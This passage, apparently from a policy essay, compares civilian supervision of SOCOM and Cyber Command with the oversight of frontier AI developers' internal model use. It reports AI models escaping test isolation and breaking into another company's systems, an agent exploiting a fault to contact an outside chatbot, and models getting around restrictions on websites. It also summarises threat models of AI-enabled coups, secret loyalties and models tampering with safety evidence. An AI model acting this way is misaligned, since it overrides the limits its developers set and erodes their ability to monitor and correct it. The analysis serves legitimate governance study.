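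The memo also seems to address the gap that GAO identified in June. Newsroom America's *Hegseth Elevates Special Operations Office, Renames It Office of Strategic Services* (2026), which summarises the Pentagon's announcement, reports that the office gains "direct budgetary and acquisition authority" over matters peculiar to special operations. How this will work is unclear, because the U.S. Code still gives SOCOM's commander the powers of a head of agency, and a memo cannot repeal that. But the commander uses those powers under the Secretary's authority, so Hegseth could probably order the commander to get the office's approval before starting a programme or signing a large contract.

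Such an order would last only as long as a Secretary supported it, as Austin's reversal of Miller's changes showed. Congress could make the change permanent by giving the civilian the powers of a head of agency and letting the commander use them by delegation. The commander could still buy equipment quickly, but the civilian could take those powers back.

More staff would help only if some of them monitored SOCOM. Hegseth's main complaint in the memo was that resources for special operations had not kept up with demand, which is an argument for a stronger advocate. The office's own description of its work, the Department of War's *Assistant Secretary of War for Special Operations and Low-Intensity Conflict*, gives it the duties of both overseeing special operations and advocating for them. These duties can conflict, because an assistant secretary who asks Congress for a larger budget has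 some reason to play down late programmes. The service secretaries have the same conflict, but they have much larger staffs and control the buying.

### Weak supervision and misuse of power

GAO documented poor access to information and a shortage of staff. It did not report that a commander had used the combined powers to escape civilian control. A commander might do that by spending the command's own budget to prepare an operation the Secretary had refused to approve, or by hiding an equipment failure from the people deciding whether to launch a mission. GAO was examining how civilians supervised purchases, so it was not looking for such cases.

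A dispute over operations in 2025 is also poor evidence that SOCOM has escaped control. In September of that year, Admiral Frank Bradley, who now leads SOCOM, oversaw strikes on boats in the Caribbean whose crews the Trump administration accused of smuggling drugs. One attack reportedly killed survivors of an earlier strike on the same vessel, and critics questioned whether the strikes were legal. But the administration directed the campaign, according to DefenseScoop. The controversy is about what civilian leaders ordered and how officers carried it out, and SOCOM's power to buy equipment has no obvious part in it.

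Civilian leaders have also kept final authority over how the command is supervised. Miller, Austin and Hegseth each changed that supervision by memo, without needing the commander's consent.

Still, the lack of known abuses is only mildly reassuring. An office that follows 11 programmes would probably miss a problem in the other 70 or so. Much of the command's most sensitive work is also secret, and GAO left out one of the six special-interest programmes because it had no unclassified data to examine. ASD(SO/LIC) has formal authority over SOCOM's most secret programmes, but the public cannot tell how well it uses that authority.

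### Supervising Cyber Command

The Principal Cyber Advisor, a civilian, has much the same authority over Cyber Command as ASD(SO/LIC) has over SOCOM. The U.S. Code makes the commander's work on budgets, requirements and training subject to the advisor's "authority, direction, and control". The 2021 law on enhanced budget control uses the same phrase, so the advisor also oversees the commander's power over spending on the Cyber Mission Force.

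Cyber Command's commander has less freedom to buy equipment than SOCOM's, because the services still manage most of the large systems that Cyber Command's teams share. More people outside the command can therefore see and delay its purchases.

SOCOM usually hands its units to a regional commander, but at Cyber Command the officer who decides that a new cyber tool is ready will often also order its use. As the services pass their systems to Cyber Command, one of the outside checks on it will weaken, and the advisor will have more to watch.

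GAO's review did not cover Cyber Command, so it does not show whether the Principal Cyber Advisor gets better or worse access to information. Katherine Sutton, who holds the post, also runs the CYBERCOM 2.0 reforms. This involves her more directly in the command's future than a distant supervisor would be, but leaves her less time for routine checks on its programmes.

### The dual-hat

Under the dual-hat arrangement, Cyber Command's commander also directs the National Security Agency (NSA), a source of power that SOCOM's commander lacks. Cyber Command and the NSA both have their headquarters at Fort Meade in Maryland.

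The advantage of having one officer lead both the NSA and Cyber Command is easiest to see when their interests conflict. Suppose the NSA has secretly gained access to a hostile military's network. Its analysts want to keep listening, but Cyber Command's planners want to use the same access to shut the network down, which would reveal the access and probably end the flow of intelligence. One officer who understands both needs can decide quickly, while two leaders might have to take the dispute to the Secretary of Defense and the Director of National Intelligence, who oversees the country's intelligence agencies.

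Those two officials sponsored a study of the arrangement in 2022. General Timothy Haugh, who later held both jobs, told Congress the study had found that separate leaders would make protecting the country "more costly and less decisive". The officials and the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff then decided to keep the dual-hat, according to the Congressional Research Service. The study is significant because its sponsors could see classified cases that outsiders cannot. But they were also responsible for the system under review, and Haugh was defending his own position when he described its conclusions.

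The case for ending the dual-hat starts from the same example. If two leaders disagreed about the network, civilian officials would hear both arguments before deciding. When one officer settles the matter, the Secretary may never learn of the disagreement. That officer might also favor operations over intelligence for years without anyone of equal rank objecting. Edward Cardon, the former head of Army Cyber Command, has also pointed out that the workload is enormous.

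The arrangement also makes both organisations depend on one appointment, so civilian leaders cannot replace the head of one without disrupting the other. In April 2025 the Pentagon announced that Haugh no longer held either job. Lieutenant General William Hartman became Cyber Command's acting commander and was still in that role in late December. Haugh's departure shows that holding both jobs does not protect an officer from civilian control.

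If the jobs were split, the NSA director might put Cyber Command's requests behind those of other users of intelligence. The command would then depend on an organisation with different priorities, which is much like the problem that led Congress to give it a budget.

Congress has not forced Cyber Command and the NSA to separate. Since 2022 it has required a yearly briefing on how they work together, and the defense act for 2026 restricts attempts to reduce the commander's responsibilities. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could order a study independent of the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies, or consider the role of civilian leadership at the NSA. Such a study could examine past conflicts between gathering intelligence and carrying out operations, and how often anyone outside Fort Meade heard about them before a decision was made.

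## How far does the comparison with AI developers hold?

A frontier AI developer, a company that trains the most capable AI models, combines building and using more completely than either military command does. It trains a model, keeps it on computers it controls, decides who else may use it, and uses it internally, often before release. Developers also face fewer outside limits than SOCOM and Cyber Command do, and most of the rules on developers' own use of their models began as company policies.

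### From training to staff use

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment (the company's own use of the model) and external deployment. During research, OpenAI trains and tests the model in isolation from the internet. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reports in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026) that a safety review of both the model and its safeguards comes before each move to the next stage.

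Internal deployment begins when staff use the model for ordinary work. The model can then reach the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and infrastructure. OpenAI regards this as a major change in risk, because the model's actions now directly affect the systems the company runs on. At this stage, it relies less on isolation and more on monitoring and the model's own behaviour.

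An AI developer can also use its own models on a larger scale than anything it offers the public. OpenAI, for example, described a team of 10,000 agents (copies of a model that carry out tasks largely on their own) that worked on the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question in mathematics.

Some AI models are used only inside the company that built them. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses a model it calls Model 2 "heavily" for coding, agent work and generating data, and has no plans to release it. Anthropic described it as one of many exploratory versions that it routinely trains and tests.

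A model that writes code and data for an AI company may help to build the next model. The military has no good equivalent, since a gunship does not help to design its successor. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary rules on catastrophic risk, warns that a system widely used at an AI company could manipulate the training of later systems and tamper with the evidence that they are safe. The company's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that for some kinds of misalignment (a model's pursuit of aims its developers did not intend), catastrophic harm is more likely to come from the company's own use of its models than from customers' use.

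### Two warnings from 2025

The people in charge of a model could also misuse it. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue that advanced AI could let a small group seize power, even in an established democracy. A coup has always needed the cooperation of many soldiers and officials, any of whom might refuse. AI systems that outperform the best human experts in weapons development, strategic planning and hacking could do much of the work of those soldiers and officials.

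The paper identifies three dangers: leaders could make an AI workforce loyal only to themselves, someone could build a secret loyalty into a model, or a few people could have exclusive access to the most dangerous abilities. Exclusive access is the closest to internal deployment. Suppose a chief executive controls a model that can break into almost any network, months before defenders have anything comparable. The executive could put thousands of copies to work on a private project without having to persuade thousands of people.

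Rival companies might prevent a coup if their models were nearly as good as the leading company's. But competition does not stop a few people inside that company from keeping its best model to themselves, and it helps less if one company gets far ahead. The argument is a forecast about systems with unusually broad abilities, and it does not show that anyone has attempted a coup.

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), from the research organisation Apollo Research, focuses more on what outsiders cannot see. It predicts that the companies building the most advanced AI systems will use them internally first. A misaligned model could then affect AI research without anyone noticing, or a company could gather enormous power unobserved. The paper recommends that developers extend their safety policies to internal use and test models for "scheming", or secretly pursuing aims of their own, before staff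 use them. It also suggests that governments could offer companies energy and better security in return for more openness.

Neither argument depends on the history of SOCOM or Cyber Command. The analogy with the commands is separate, and its value depends on how closely the limits on AI developers resemble those on the commands.

Apollo's complaint that internal use lacked rules is less true now than in April 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic review models before staff use them. Anthropic has also promised to publish an analysis within 30 days of deciding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds than any it has already analysed. But that promise depends on the company's own judgement of the risk.

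Internal arrangements can also have weaker protections than public ones. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an eleven-month period, ending in April 2026, when contractors used models without the filters meant to stop the models from helping to make biological weapons. Outsiders might never have learned of this if Anthropic had not disclosed it in its August *Risk Report*.

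### Money, people and the first user

AI developers have no counterpart to Congress's control of SOCOM's budget. They get their money from investors and customers, who can refuse to pay but mostly judge whether the company will be profitable or its product useful. Investors and customers do not normally vote on whether staff should use a particular model, and investors may even push the company to move faster.

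A developer also hires, pays and promotes its own people, without relying on anything like the military services. Its employees can still act as a check and, unlike soldiers, they can resign. Anthropic promises to share unredacted risk reports with at least 200 employees and to let staff report breaches of its policy anonymously. It also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop them from raising safety concerns publicly. This check will weaken if models take over more of the work, as Davidson and colleagues fear, because fewer people will be able to notice a problem or refuse an order.

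Someone else normally commands the missions of SOCOM's forces. An AI developer has no such default. It supplies models to customers, but it usually uses them first, and it is the only user of Model 2. Developers therefore resemble Cyber Command more than SOCOM, since Cyber Command's principal mission is to direct operations. However, a developer chooses its own missions, while Cyber Command receives them from the President and the Secretary of Defense.

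### Supervisors and inspectors

AI developers also have supervisors, although the companies set up most of these arrangements themselves. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders makes recommendations, senior management accepts or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the decisions. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a staff member, decide whether a risk assessment is good enough and what to do about deployment. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has no financial stake in the company and helps choose its directors.

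Anthropic's rules are stricter in one case. If the company's argument for going ahead depends heavily on the claim that its models add little to the risk other developers already create, the board and the trust must both approve the report. A stronger check makes sense here because any company in a race could make that argument.

Outside reviewers have shown some independence. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, reviewed the argument in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report that models automating research posed very little catastrophic risk. METR had access to some unpublished material. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. METR had no power to stop Anthropic from using the model, much as GAO can criticise a SOCOM programme but not cancel it.

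In April 2026 Anthropic gave the trust the power to request an outside review and approve the reviewers, according to the company's account of its policy changes. The trust had not used this power for the August report when Zvi Mowshowitz discussed that report in *Anthropic Risk Report*. He thought the trust should use it next time at the latest.

A developer can also keep an outside tester away. Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, reported that Anthropic had for the first time left Britain's AI Security Institute out of its pre-release tests. SOCOM similarly refused to let its civilian supervisor's staff attend a briefing, but those staff could cite a Pentagon directive that entitled them to information. The British institute works with developers largely by agreement. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*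 (2026), it argued that risks now appear earlier, during development, but it did not seek to impose requirements on companies.

The closest counterpart to an inspector inside the organisation is new. In September 2026 *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a paper from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, recommended giving independent assessors much the same access as employees to a developer's systems, staff and documents. Most outside testers use the same kind of connection to a model as customers do, so they learn little about what permissions staff give the model or whether anyone reads the monitoring alerts. The paper also called for continuous assessments, detailed public reports at least every quarter and a clear way to escalate serious concerns.

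In November OpenAI announced a pilot with four organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out procedures for settling disputes, disclosing conflicts of interest and publishing findings. These assessors should be more independent than SOCOM's inspector general, who belongs to the commander's staff. But they are there because OpenAI invited them, while Congress created the inspector general's post by law. The pilot is too recent to show what happens when an assessor finds something the company would prefer not to publish.

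### What three state laws add

State laws make some of these practices compulsory. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework that covers catastrophic risks from their own use of models, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. They must also send the state's emergency services office regular summaries of their assessments of those risks, which gives the state some information about models the public cannot use.

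The law requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. It also protects whistleblowers. OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework in May to explain how its practices fit this law and the European Union's code for general-purpose AI.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Paypers reported in November 2026 that it will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. A first violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million, which is less than 0.2% of such a developer's annual revenue.

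Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. The audits do not begin until 2028, and until then the most detailed outside examinations will probably remain voluntary.

These duties to publish, report and undergo audits differ from Congress's power over SOCOM because Congress can refuse money before a programme begins, while an incident report arrives after something has gone wrong. The laws also have different origins. Congress wrote SOCOM's powers into law over the Pentagon's objections, whereas, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the California and New York laws used company safety frameworks as a foundation.

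Basing a law on existing practice is still useful, because a company can easily change a voluntary policy. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026. Some changes strengthened outside review, but the February version dropped the company's commitment to reduce its own risks to acceptable levels whatever its rivals did. A developer bound by such a law can still rewrite its framework, but it must keep one.

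### A builder that tried to limit a user

A dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon in early 2026 raised the opposite problem, in which a builder tried to limit how someone else used its product. The Pentagon wanted to be able to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to allow their use for mass surveillance of people in the United States or for weapons that choose and attack targets with no human involved. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, confirmed the refusal in a public statement on 26 February, arguing in part that current models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons.

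Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, responded by declaring Anthropic a supply chain risk, which threatened its business with other defense contractors. The company sued in March, and a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures that month. But in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation while the case continued.

Usually, the military service that builds a force has no say in how it is used. The Pentagon could argue that an AI supplier should have no more say than the Army does. Voters can remove a President but not a company's chief executive, and a commander cannot wait for a supplier's approval during an operation.

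Anthropic's position was stronger on weapons than on surveillance. A manufacturer often knows better than its customer when a product is likely to fail, so its warning about reliability deserves weight. Whether a government should use a lawful form of surveillance is a political question, and the developer has no special expertise in it. But a private company, unlike the Army, can normally refuse to sell on terms it dislikes.

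The disagreement became public because the Pentagon and its supplier were separate organisations. If the Pentagon had built the model itself, the same objection might have come from an engineer whom a superior could overrule in private. Yet a supplier's refusal matters only if the government cannot easily replace that supplier. Davidson and colleagues recommend that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent companies. This would make a secret loyalty in one company's model less dangerous, but it would also make a company that objected easier to replace.

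### Owners, rivals and the chain of command

AI developers differ greatly from the two commands because they are outside the military chain of command. Civilian leaders can overrule or replace a military commander. Public officials can investigate or prosecute a company's chief executive, but normally only the board can dismiss one. But a developer has no legal authority to use force. A commander can lawfully send armed troops into another country on the President's orders, while an executive who used a model to attack a foreign network would usually be committing a crime.

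Competition also affects developers in a way that has no military counterpart. If SOCOM pauses a boat programme, no rival American command will take over its missions, but a developer that stops using its best model may fall behind. When Anthropic changed its policy in February, its stated reason was that if one careful company paused alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. The argument is plausible, but it is also convenient for a company that wants to continue. Competition can also help, because customers who distrust one developer can switch to another.

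### Could someone else use the models?

One way to separate the two roles would be to bar developers from using a model in their own work until an outside body approved its release. This rule would not have covered some of the most serious incidents of 2026, because they happened before staff began using the models for ordinary work.

Training and testing a modern model involve letting it act, so a builder cannot entirely avoid using it. In July, OpenAI's models escaped their isolation during a cybersecurity test and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, another AI company. The main model involved was one OpenAI had not planned to release. In September, an agent in training exploited a configuration fault to send questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began to investigate three minutes later, but OpenAI took about two and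 a half hours to stop the work.

A ban would also remove a good way of finding faults. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model designed to work on its own for long periods. Staff saw unwanted behaviour that the company's tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, improved the model and its monitoring, and then restored limited access. When OpenAI replayed earlier cases, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted behaviour and missed only incidents the company judged minor.

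Anthropic has had similar experiences. Its *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes models that got around restrictions or took actions they should not have taken on real websites. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic notified the agencies and judged the effects minimal.

The two companies' accounts are better evidence for keeping builders close to users than SOCOM's record, in which almost every programme consulted its users early and many were late anyway. OpenAI could point to particular failures that its tests had missed and staff use had revealed. But both companies have an interest in continuing to use their models, and their accounts support only limited, closely watched use. A company can learn how a model behaves without giving it to the whole workforce or using it to build the next one.

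Letting another organisation use a model first would also have drawbacks. Its staff would know less about how the developer trained the model and might take longer to get a fault corrected. Thieves would have another copy of the model to target. Safety researchers also need access. OpenAI, for example, uses groups of its strongest models to look for weaknesses in the isolation around its research systems.

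A more workable approach would leave the model with the developer but separate some of the decisions. The team that needs a model to meet a deadline should not also decide whether it is safe to use. OpenAI has done something like this with the power to stop a model. Its Control Room, a central system for managing research work, can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order, even if the researchers did not build a stop function into their own programs. This protects against a careless team, but not against senior managers who control both the team and the Control Room.

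For models that can automate AI research, Anthropic's policy recommends that the whole industry adopt controls that would restrict even a company's chief executive, but Anthropic does not promise to adopt them unilaterally. Anthropic itself plans to keep records of all critical development work and use AI to search them for suspicious behaviour by people or models. These records would be a check on the chief executive only if someone outside the executive's control could read them and act on them.

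Davidson and colleagues would also have developers share their most advanced systems with several other parties. A government institute or an independent safety group could receive a model at the same time as the developer's staff, which would reduce the company's exclusive advantage while still letting it look for faults. But abilities useful for defence can also help attackers. OpenAI already limits its strongest cybersecurity and biology tools to people it has vetted, and sharing unreleased models would require at least as much care.

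Any of these checks would take time, but there is little public evidence on how much. After the September incident OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models until 1 October, a pause of 11 days. It used the time to investigate and to add two independent layers of protection. The pause also disrupted safety work by interrupting tests that might have found other faults.
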